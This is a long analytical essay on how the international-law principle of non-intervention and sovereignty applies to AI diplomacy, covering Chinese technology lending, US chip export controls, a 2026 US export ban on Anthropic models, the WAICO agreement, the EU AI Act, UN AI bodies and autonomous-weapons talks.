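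The contracts show that the promise is only partly true. *How China Lends* (2021), by Anna Gelpern and colleagues, examines 100 loan agreements between Chinese state lenders and governments in 24 developing countries. Many had confidentiality clauses. Every China Development Bank contract among them let the bank demand immediate repayment if the borrower broke off diplomatic relations with China, which a government would have to do to recognise Taiwan. That is a political condition on foreign policy, one of the matters the Nicaragua judgment protects. China also normally requires borrowers to spend at least half of a concessional export loan on Chinese goods and services, so a telephone network built with such a loan tends to come from Huawei or ZTE, China's two large equipment makers.

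China argues that none of these terms requires a borrower to govern in a particular way. A lender may choose its borrowers, just as the United States could decide whether to help Nicaragua, and Western donors also tie aid to purchases from their own companies. This defence works against a charge of unlawful intervention, but it doesn't support the claim that the aid has no conditions. It is also hard to reconcile with China's view that the United States interferes when it makes trade depend on a country's policies.

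Critics worry more about the equipment's effects once it is installed. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial-recognition AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. It found no such pattern in purchases of American AI. The purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions but may not have caused it, since a government that fears protests may both buy the technology and rig elections.

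The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter found a similar split among countries that received Huawei projects financed by the Chinese state. Digital repression increased in the autocracies, but the projects had no visible effect in more democratic countries, which tend to have privacy laws and courts that enforce them. The studies suggest that China mostly supplies what a government already wants, with little sign that it requires anyone to adopt its surveillance methods.

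Some allegations are more direct. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan security officials read the encrypted messages of the opposition politician Bobi Wine. Huawei denied this, and the newspaper found no evidence that the Chinese government or the company's executives had ordered it. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had built as a gift, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China called the report absurd, and African Union officials also rejected it. If the report was true, the data transfers would clearly have violated sovereignty under the position the Union later took on unauthorised access.

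Helping Uganda's police would not have required breaking the non-intervention rule. Under the Nicaragua judgment, a state may assist another at the request of its government, but not at the request of the opposition. The rule protects states, and in practice a government speaks for its state. The rule therefore allows a country to sell surveillance equipment to a president facing protests but not to secretly arm the protesters, even though both affect who will govern. Human rights treaties may separately forbid what the president does with the equipment.

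AI models with published weights reduce some of these concerns. Several Chinese companies release such models, and a ministry can run one on its own computers, where the supplier can't see its data or switch the model off. The model may still repeat official Chinese positions on subjects such as Taiwan, because Chinese rules require public AI services to reflect "core socialist values". Users can remove much of this by retraining the model, if they notice it and have the skills.

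### American chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines used to make them. American officials say they want to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons and intelligence work. They add that no country is obliged to arm a rival, the same defence nuclear exporters give for withholding enrichment technology.

A refusal to sell is hard to call intervention under the Nicaragua judgment unless the seller has promised to trade. The United States has arguably made such a promise to China, because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally prohibit restrictions on exports. China brought a complaint under those rules in December 2022. The rules have a security exception, and the United States insists that each state judges its own security needs. That argument looked weaker in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to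 let Nvidia sell a more advanced chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue, since a payment does not obviously remove any danger the sale poses. The policy has kept shifting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on relations with China in November 2026.

China's complaint about how far the controls extend is stronger. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over certain goods made entirely abroad if the manufacturer used American technology or software. A Taiwanese factory may therefore need an American licence to ship a Taiwanese-made chip to China. For compliance, the United States relies on the factory owner's wish to keep buying American tools and does not send officials into the factory.

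US export controls also affect countries that have no dispute with the United States. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which let eighteen partners buy advanced chips fairly freely, capped sales to most other countries, and kept China, Russia and other states under arms embargoes almost entirely shut out. Poland and Portugal faced caps although they belong to NATO and the EU. The rule also controlled exports of unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Kurosaki notes that officials would have refused licences by default for most destinations. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

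Without the caps, the United States bargains with each buyer, and some of the terms concern the buyer's other partners. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the United States approved large chip sales to G42 on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. The Emirates could have refused and been no worse off than before the offer, so the bargain is hard to describe as coercion, though an Emirati official might say that Washington had made the country choose between suppliers. That would change if the United States threatened to cut off chips that an existing agreement guaranteed. Governments could also withhold chips to penalize countries that refuse AI rules.

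### The ban on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the United States briefly applied export controls to two AI models that Anthropic had just released, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive on 12 June that the controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. An official said another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, which means using specially designed prompts to get around the model's safety rules. The administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

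Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 completely. For eighteen days, a hospital in Canada or a bank in Japan had no more right to use the models than a Russian ministry did. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

Critics doubted both the motive for the ban and its effect. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it in response. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, saw a pattern of escalating pressure on the company. It also pointed out that Chinese systems, many with fewer safeguards, would probably match Fable 5 within months and were not subject to American controls. This weakens the security case for the ban, though a delay of some months may still be worthwhile if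 people need the time to repair vulnerable software.

The ban was almost certainly not unlawful intervention, since the United States made no demands of foreign governments and had not promised them access. It still worried governments that had built services on American models. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the sudden removal of America's best models had undermined the government's own AI export programme. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, also saw other countries' plans for AI sovereignty as an obstacle to that programme.

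### Pax Silica

Ten new partners joined Pax Silica, the American-led partnership for chip, AI and mineral supply chains, at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, while the ban was in force. They included the EU, Germany, Kazakhstan and five Latin American countries, among them Panama, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The State Department had launched the partnership in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

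The partnership offers some money as well as principles. The State Department plans three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, partly for a system that verifies the origin of chips and minerals and speeds them through customs. The system will be tested first in Panama's ports. Supporters can fairly say that governments are free to choose their trading partners and that a non-binding text doesn't take away any country's sovereignty.

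China could object to Pax Silica on grounds it set out with Russia in May 2025, before the partnership existed. Their joint declaration condemned "division along ideological lines" and insisted on a right to normal trade. The legal argument is weak because states have no general right to buy from an unwilling seller. The objection is more persuasive when applied to the pressure on small countries to pick a side. Panama left China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme in February 2025, shortly after President Trump had threatened to take back the Panama Canal and declined to rule out military force. No public evidence links the threat to Panama's decision to join Pax Silica sixteen months later. But if a government joins a partnership because it fears force, the partnership's voluntary form does not make the pressure lawful.

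### Laws that reach abroad

International law has long distinguished between making a rule and enforcing it. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission, but left states wide freedom to apply their laws at home to events elsewhere. Most lawyers now think a state needs a genuine connection to what it regulates, such as the nationality of the people involved or an effect inside the country, but they disagree about how strong that connection must be.

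The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign firms if the output of their system is used in the EU. For example, if a company in India with no office in Europe used AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Spain, the Act's rules on high-risk systems would apply. The heaviest fines are 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act has so far had less effect than these provisions suggest, because in 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk duties by sixteen months.

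The EU defends this as ordinary product regulation. A foreign carmaker must meet European safety standards to sell cars in Europe, and no country calls that interference. The defence is good for rules about the systems sold in Europe, but weaker for the Act's copyright rule. Developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, according to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the training took place. So an American company that trained a model lawfully in Texas may have to change how it trains there in order to sell in Germany. It can avoid the rule by staying out of the European market, which few large companies can afford to do.

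American officials have objected most strongly to the EU's rules on online platforms, which they describe as censorship of Americans and a tax on American companies. In August 2025 President Trump threatened higher tariffs and restrictions on chip exports for countries that kept digital taxes or similar rules. In December the State Department barred five Europeans, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, from the United States for what it called extraterritorial censorship. President Macron of France called this "intimidation and coercion" directed against European digital sovereignty.

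Macron's charge fits the tariff threat better than the visa bans, because each state decides which foreigners to admit, as Britain did with residents of Hong Kong. The tariff threat set a penalty for keeping a specific domestic law, which lawyers call coercion as extortion. It comes closest of the practices discussed here to the classic description of intervention, although the Nicaragua judgment suggests that a court would still hesitate to call it unlawful on that ground. Since December 2023, an EU regulation has allowed the bloc to retaliate when another country uses or threatens trade measures to force a change in European policy. The regulation describes such pressure as interference in legitimate sovereign choices, so European governments that vote against resolutions on unilateral coercive measures have accepted much of the idea behind those resolutions.

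### Have China and Russia kept to their own declaration?

In their June 2016 declaration on international law, China and Russia condemned the "extraterritorial application of national law by States not in conformity with international law" as a violation of non-intervention (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *The Declaration of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation*, 2016). The American Society of International Law cites an analysis that calls the declaration "a defensive political document", written when both countries faced criticism over Crimea and the South China Sea.

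They repeated the clause in 2025 and made two changes to the surrounding text. The 2016 version condemned interference aimed at changing a legitimate government. The *Joint Declaration of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) condemns any interference and mentions a change of government only as one case. It also opposes "long-arm jurisdiction", China's usual name for American sanctions and export controls that apply to foreigners.

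Five months later China announced a long-arm rule of its own. From December 2025, foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the products' value. Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Officials would have examined requests case by case where the metals were for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. In November 2025 China suspended the rule for a year as part of a truce with the United States.

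China can say that it condemned only unlawful extraterritorial laws and that its controls protect national security. The United States says the same of its chip rules, and neither declaration contains a test that would allow only one of them. China's best argument is that it copied an American practice to resist it. This might be lawful as a countermeasure against the United States if the American rules were themselves unlawful, but the Chinese rule also covered companies in countries that had done nothing to China.

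The national security law that China imposed on Hong Kong in 2020 is harder to defend. Article 38 applies it to offences committed outside Hong Kong by people who are not permanent residents, so a Canadian who campaigns in Toronto for sanctions on Hong Kong could in theory be prosecuted on arriving in Hong Kong. Hong Kong police have offered rewards of HK$1 million for the arrest of activists living abroad.

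Russia's record is worse than China's, because it has broken the declaration's central commitments, while China has departed from the text in ways that other large economies also do. In February 2024 Russia's interior ministry put Estonia's prime minister, Kaja Kallas, on a wanted list, and Russian officials linked this to the removal of Soviet war monuments in Estonia, which is clearly a domestic matter. The declaration also condemns unilateral military intervention and attempts to replace legitimate governments, and Russia violated both parts when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and tried to take its capital.

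### Sovereign AI

Governments that depend on foreign AI have seen chip rules change several times in four years and two leading models disappear overnight. Many have responded by starting their own AI programmes. Kurosaki reports that the Sovereign AI Index of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, listed nearly 130 national initiatives in more than 50 countries by January 2026. These range from data centres to models for languages that American companies serve badly.

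*Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) lists eight things AI sovereignty depends on, including data, models, computing power, energy and trained people, and concludes that most countries cannot be self-sufficient in all of them. The distribution of computing power supports this conclusion. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries.

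A national programme can still remove some kinds of dependence. Suppose Kenya's health ministry runs an openly published model on its own computers in Nairobi. The US government cannot switch the model off, and a foreign court cannot order a cloud company to hand over the patients' records, as American courts can order American companies to do even when the data is stored abroad. Kenyan engineers can also inspect and retrain the model, so they are not bound by a supplier's rules about what it may discuss.

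The same ministry would still need foreign chips. The most advanced ones come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which use Dutch machines that contain American parts, so the Taiwanese, Dutch or American government could interrupt the supply. The chips already in Nairobi would keep working until they wore out, but each new generation would make them less competitive. The model would also become outdated. Its developer, probably Chinese or American, might not publish the next version, and Kenya could not afford to train a replacement of the same quality.

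Belli therefore recommends that countries keep their options open while still depending on others, for example by using systems that work with more than one supplier and by sharing costs with neighbours. This is more realistic than building everything at home. A government that can change suppliers within a few months is much harder to pressure, even if it makes none of the equipment itself. But using several suppliers can also cause disputes, since American officials may object to Chinese equipment in the same data centre, as they did with G42.

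Sovereign AI also does not protect a country from harm from abroad. Kenya could own every machine in its health service, and someone in another country could still use a more capable model to attack its hospitals.

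## How do governments use the principle in AI diplomacy?

A country that owns its AI systems can still be harmed through systems owned by others, so governments have also tried to agree on common rules. China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, both refuse to let outsiders control their AI industries, though they give different reasons. Both have still accepted a few shared limits.

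### China's case for AI sovereignty

President Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* in October 2023, at a forum on China's Belt and Road programme. Under its main passage on sovereignty, anyone who provides AI products or services to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". The official English version translates the Chinese verb *ganshe* as "intervening", a legal term that implies coercion, although the passage does not require coercion.

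Much of this is uncontroversial, and the EU's AI Act already holds foreign suppliers to European law. The difficulty is with "social order". An American chatbot that accurately answers a question about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square may well disturb the social order as the Chinese government understands it, even though nobody in the United States has coerced anyone.

China also uses the initiative to apply sovereignty to the supply of AI technology. It says that all countries, whatever their size or political system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", and it opposes exclusive groups and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. This is a complaint about American chip controls. To call those controls interference, China must also claim that countries have a right to the technology, much as some states meeting in Dubai in 2012 demanded a right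 of access to telecommunications.

China does want some international rules. Its initiative calls for testing AI systems by level of risk, keeping AI under human control, and discussing a new international institution at the UN. Two weeks later, China joined the United States, the EU and others in the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. China's main demand is that governments make the rules in a body where they all have a seat, and that the rules leave room for different political systems.

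In July 2026 China presented a position paper on "global cyber governance in the digital intelligent age" to the UN's new permanent forum on information security. According to CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, the paper extends cyber sovereignty to AI by promoting each state's freedom to choose its own AI technologies. China can cite this freedom when American officials press a country to remove Chinese equipment, as they did in the Emirates, and a government that buys a surveillance system can cite it against foreign critics. CEIAS objects that in practice the idea means deferring to state control of information and treating authoritarian technology as a legitimate alternative to rights-based systems.

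The objection is fair, though the older legal rule also protects unelected governments, so the problem did not begin with China. China has extended the rule to a technology that makes watching citizens much cheaper.

China's partners use similar language. A text from the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation makes respect for national sovereignty the basis for coordinating their AI strategies, rules and technical standards. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces the text.

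### What the WAICO agreement requires

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. No country formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more soon followed, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all 37 in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The list does not include the United States, India or any EU member. By November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, Xinhua reported.

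Respect for sovereignty is one of the organisation's declared principles. The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), which opened the day after the signing, lists it alongside the UN Charter, equality and the diversity of civilisations. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement establishes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the Charter.

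The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) summarises the agreement's main articles. Article 2 sets broad aims, such as widening access to AI and dealing with its risks collectively. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists its tasks, including matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source development. Members' clearest duty is to pay an annual contribution, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The organisation may also take money from companies and individuals if its Council agrees and the money does not distort its purposes.

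Magliveras mentions no limit on what a member may build, no inspections and no clause on settling disputes. Without such a clause, a member that accused another of breaking the agreement could negotiate or complain, but could go to an international court only if the other state had separately accepted that court's jurisdiction.

Chinese officials present WAICO's lack of constraints as a reason to join. Xinhua reported after the signing that membership would not place "unnecessary" restrictions on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. Kazakhstan saw the agreement the same way. Its AI ministry published a draft before the signing and expected no negative legal consequences, according to Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*. On 25 June 2026, its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the papers for the country to join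 the American-led Pax Silica partnership, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). Three weeks later, he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

WAICO's voting rules protect sovereignty less than those of the UN's forum on information security, where a member cannot be outvoted. WAICO's Council tries to decide by consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can carry a decision. A quorum is two-thirds of the membership. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend, and if all 20 voted, 14 could decide for everyone. (Magliveras puts the number at 13, which is just short of two-thirds of 20.)

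How much this matters depends on what the Council has the power to decide. Magliveras thinks it could eventually issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. If it did, a majority could bind a government that had voted against them, and China would have created the kind of supranational authority that its diplomats usually warn against. The tasks in Article 3 are mostly about coordination, so binding rules look unlikely for now. The Council will probably vote first on budgets, staff and which standards to promote.

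A member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice, but it still owes whatever it owed before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, though it imposes much heavier obligations.

The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026, and the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so. Magliveras worries that the threshold is too low, because an organisation with three members and a quorum of two would hardly be multilateral.

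WAICO so far fits the diplomatic stance of non-interference very well, because it offers cooperation and asks for almost nothing that governments might resent. SESEC is concerned about standards, however, because most members have limited technical capacity and the organisation's open structure could lead either to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese standards by default. A ministry that trains its staff on Chinese systems and writes its procurement rules around them may later find it expensive to change, even though nobody has coerced it. The same is true of a ministry that builds on American cloud services.

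The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference seems to go further on risk than the agreement does. It calls for AI to always remain under human control, for emergency response mechanisms "on a global scale", and for AI agents whose behaviour people can trace. It also asks the world's leading AI companies to develop their models prudently and build in the necessary guardrails, but does not specify who would check whether they had complied.

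### The American refusal

American officials usually speak of sovereignty and freedom from bureaucracy rather than non-interference, the term Chinese officials use. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

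That September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He said the way forward depended partly on "the independence and sovereignty of nations", a phrase that could also appear in a Chinese position paper. But a day earlier President Trump had promised the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to use AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The administration was willing to accept international checks on a technology that other states might misuse, as long as it designed them.

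The administration also distrusts the international bodies that would write the rules. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 complained that these bodies had proposed burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. American officials therefore see a UN process partly as a way for China to gain influence over American companies.

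President Trump repeated the refusal at the November 2026 summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, in Shenzhen, China. Bloomberg reported that he told other leaders AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

The two refusals lead to different policies. China is willing to join and even host an international organisation, as long as it respects each state's choice of political system and does not command its members. The United States objects to the organisation itself, arguing that it would slow innovation and give other governments a say over American companies. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the Shanghai conference as part of a contest for soft power. China gains from the contrast, because a government in Africa or South-East Asia that wants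 a voice in AI governance receives an invitation from China and a warning from the United States. However, the Chinese invitation comes with few rules that would limit China.

Each side can also point to an inconsistency in the other's argument. The United States says it rejects global control, but it has used its chip rules to try to decide which foreign companies may buy which chips. China says all states should have an equal say, but it has not proposed any body that could overrule it on the models its companies build. Both governments seem to value sovereignty most when it protects their own developers.

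### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have endorsed some shared limits on AI in writing. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July 2024 it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, with the United States among the co-sponsors. Neither resolution is binding, and neither covers military AI. They show at least that the two governments could accept each other's wording when it required little of them.

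In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government talks on AI and issued no joint statement. The most specific commitment came that November in Lima, where Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, so each can quote the other's account. They did not sign a treaty, and neither can inspect the other's command system.

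In September 2026 the two governments agreed to create a channel on AI safety. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, reports described two further understandings, one on "minimum guardrails" for AI and one on keeping humans involved in military decisions. Because these points rest on officials' accounts of the talks, they are harder to use than the Lima statement. If an American official later complained that a Chinese system lacked the minimum guardrails, China could reply that it had understood the phrase differently, and there would be no agreed wording to consult.

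The phrases are also vague. "Minimum guardrails" could mean a common standard or only that each government will have some rules of its own. Human involvement is a weaker idea than human control. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target on a machine's list is involved in the decision, but many people would hesitate to say the officer controls it. The Shenzhen understanding seems to cover much more military activity than the Lima statement, but with weaker commitments.

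A safety channel is easier to reconcile with non-interference than any rule about AI models, because it lets one government warn another or ask about an accident without claiming a right to an answer. The Cold War hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union is an example of how to make such a channel dependable. The June 1963 memorandum that established it had an annex specifying the telegraph circuit, its route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio link. Both sides knew where a message would arrive, and neither gave up any freedom of action. An AI channel would need similar decisions about who answers, how quickly, and which incidents justify using it.

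All this may mean that the two governments will accept binding limits later, as the Soviet Union eventually accepted missile inspectors. Or they may prefer vague understandings because these calm other countries and commit neither side. The evidence so far fits both explanations. The nuclear commitment is perhaps the more encouraging part, since both governments put it in writing. But it also required the least change, because neither has shown any wish to let a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

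### Europe, India, South-East Asia and Africa

The EU is the most willing to treat AI policy as a subject for binding international law. In September 2024 it signed a framework convention on AI that requires governments to keep their use of the technology consistent with human rights and democracy. The convention comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. According to GPPi, a Berlin think tank, the Council began work on the convention in spring 2022, and states outside Europe may join its treaties, which lets a regional body set standards for a wider group. Between parties to the convention, a government's use of AI against its own citizens would no longer be a purely domestic matter.

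European governments still protected themselves and their allies. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each party may also choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or use other measures, a compromise that helped the United States and others to sign. Parties settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. They can leave on about three months' notice, which makes the convention easier to leave than the WAICO agreement. According to Magliveras, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the convention by August 2026 and none had ratified it.

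India puts sovereignty at the centre of its policy but applies it mainly to data. At the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented five principles for AI. One was national sovereignty, meaning that data belongs to those who produce it. The summit's declaration, which the United States and China endorsed, promotes voluntary cooperation that respects national sovereignty. India also joined Pax Silica at the summit and has stayed out of WAICO. It directs the principle at large foreign companies that collect Indian data at least as much as at foreign governments.

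ASEAN applies its strict version of non-interference to AI. Its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, published in February 2024, is voluntary and addressed largely to companies. It recommends practices such as assessing risk and deciding how closely a person should supervise a system, and leaves each member to make its own laws. European officials had hoped for something closer to the EU's AI Act. At least seven of ASEAN's eleven members have joined WAICO, but Singapore, which has the region's most advanced AI policy, does not appear on SESEC's list.

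The African Union puts development first in its AI policy. Its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which African ministers endorsed in July 2024, asks members to use AI's benefits, build skills and computing capacity, reduce risks, attract investment and cooperate. The strategy encourages national laws that suit African conditions, and it attributes foreign dependence to a lack of capacity as well as to foreign pressure. The emphasis is different in the Union's position on hacking, which takes one of the strictest views of sovereignty in the world. Governments have less use for a rule that keeps foreigners out when they want foreign investors to build data centres.

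### The UN Dialogue and its scientific panel

In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others to discuss it. Both deal only with civilian AI. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country.

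The United States objected even to this panel. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against. China, Russia and America's main European allies voted in favour. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. That objection is hard to defend given the panel's terms of reference, because scientists who write reports cannot dictate anything. It makes more sense as a worry about precedent, like the American refusal in Dubai.

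The panel's experts declined to recommend policy, as governments had asked. The panel's mandate is to produce reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. In the summary of their July 2026 preliminary report, the experts describe their aim as a balanced analysis, meaning one that judges the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism.

The UN's climate panel works in a similar way, and governments have still used its findings to justify treaties. But if the AI panel's experts conclude that a certain kind of model is dangerous, they can't recommend that governments stop companies from building it. A minister who dislikes the finding can accept the science and say that the response is a national decision. This is the arrangement's main merit for a government that values non-interference, and it probably explains why so many very different governments could support the panel.

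The Dialogue's first session, in July 2026, produced a summary by the two co-chairs. The advantage of a summary over a negotiated text is that no single government can veto a sentence in it, but for the same reason it commits nobody. A government that dislikes a point in it can say that the summary merely records what someone else said.

In the consultation for the Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first among their priorities, while most other groups ranked safety first. This may be because most UN members have no company that could train an advanced model. Their officials worry about electricity, skills and the price of chips, and may see safety rules as a matter for countries with large AI laboratories. Capacity-building also doesn't require any government to give something up, whereas safety rules would eventually require someone to stop an activity or allow outside inspection.

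People in developing countries who rank capacity-building first may still want safety. Safety also depends partly on capacity, since a ministry without engineers cannot check a foreign model for dangerous flaws. But the ranking does affect bargaining. WAICO also puts capacity-building first, and the Shanghai chair's statement calls for urgent action on the uneven distribution of resources. Governments that want stricter safety rules will have to offer some access to the technology in return, as the negotiators of the nuclear treaty did.

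### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

WAICO, the UN Dialogue and the European convention all exclude military AI, so governments have the fewest places to discuss the kind of AI whose mistakes might kill people fastest. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has met under it since 2017 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

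The group works by consensus, so any one state can block a treaty or a sentence in a report. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. Many states then wanted to negotiate a binding treaty. At the convention's review conference in December 2021, the United States, Russia and India opposed this, and the conference agreed only to continue talking. The following March, Russia held up the experts' agenda, so they had to begin their meeting informally.

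Opponents of a treaty have legal arguments as well as military interests. Russia and the United States have maintained that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, since it prohibits attacks on civilians with any weapon. India has argued that a treaty would be premature. Supporters reply that the existing rules assume a person who can judge whether a target is lawful, and that a commander who launches a drone swarm may not know what it will strike.

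China's position shows how a state can support a ban and give up little. China has said since 2018 that it favours prohibiting the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But in its working papers it describes these weapons as ones that are lethal, act without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and extend their own abilities by learning. Hardly any army would want a weapon it could not stop, and if a weapon must have all these features to be banned, an engineer could take it outside the ban by adding a way to call it back.

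In 2023 the parties asked the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, leaving open whether it would be binding. The group was to report to the next review conference, in November 2026, which would also work by consensus. The group has mainly discussed a two-part approach that would ban weapons nobody could use lawfully and set conditions for the rest, such as limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate.

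States that wanted to move faster turned to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2024, 166 states voted for extra consultations in New York, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The Assembly can discuss a treaty, but it cannot make an unwilling state join one. The United States joined the opponents in November 2025, when an Assembly committee voted on a similar resolution. States have also declined to endorse voluntary texts. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration on responsible use, and the United States and China did not.

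Governments have practical reasons to work hard to block a treaty, even though it could never bind them without their signature. A treaty supported by most of the world makes a weapon harder to sell and harder for allies to accept on their soil, and it gives critics a text to quote. The ban on anti-personnel landmines is an example. When the 1980 convention produced only weak limits on mines, Canada and other countries left that forum and finished a separate treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India did not join, but the United States restricted its own use of mines for years afterwards, largely because of the stigma.

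A similar group could now write a treaty on autonomous weapons without the military powers. The treaty would respect those powers' sovereignty because it would not bind them, but it would also leave out the armies most likely to use such weapons. Supporters of the consensus forum therefore have a reasonable argument for continuing to negotiate there, although the consensus rule that keeps Russia and the United States in the talks also lets either of them block an agreement.

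## Is dangerous AI development a state's own affair?

Customary international law binds even a state that refuses every treaty on AI. It requires each government to take reasonable steps to stop people on its territory from harming other states, a standard lawyers call due diligence. If this standard covers the building of advanced AI, no government can treat the subject as wholly domestic, because under the 1923 nationality opinion a matter is no longer wholly domestic once a relevant international obligation applies to it. Each state would owe this obligation to all other states, not only to its treaty partners, because it would come from custom.

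### Smoke, mines and greenhouse gases

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal ruled that a state may not use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. The smelter stayed open, but the company had to install measuring instruments and keep its emissions below limits that varied with the season. Canada had already agreed to pay for past damage, so the ruling is weaker authority than its fame suggests for what a state owes without such an agreement.

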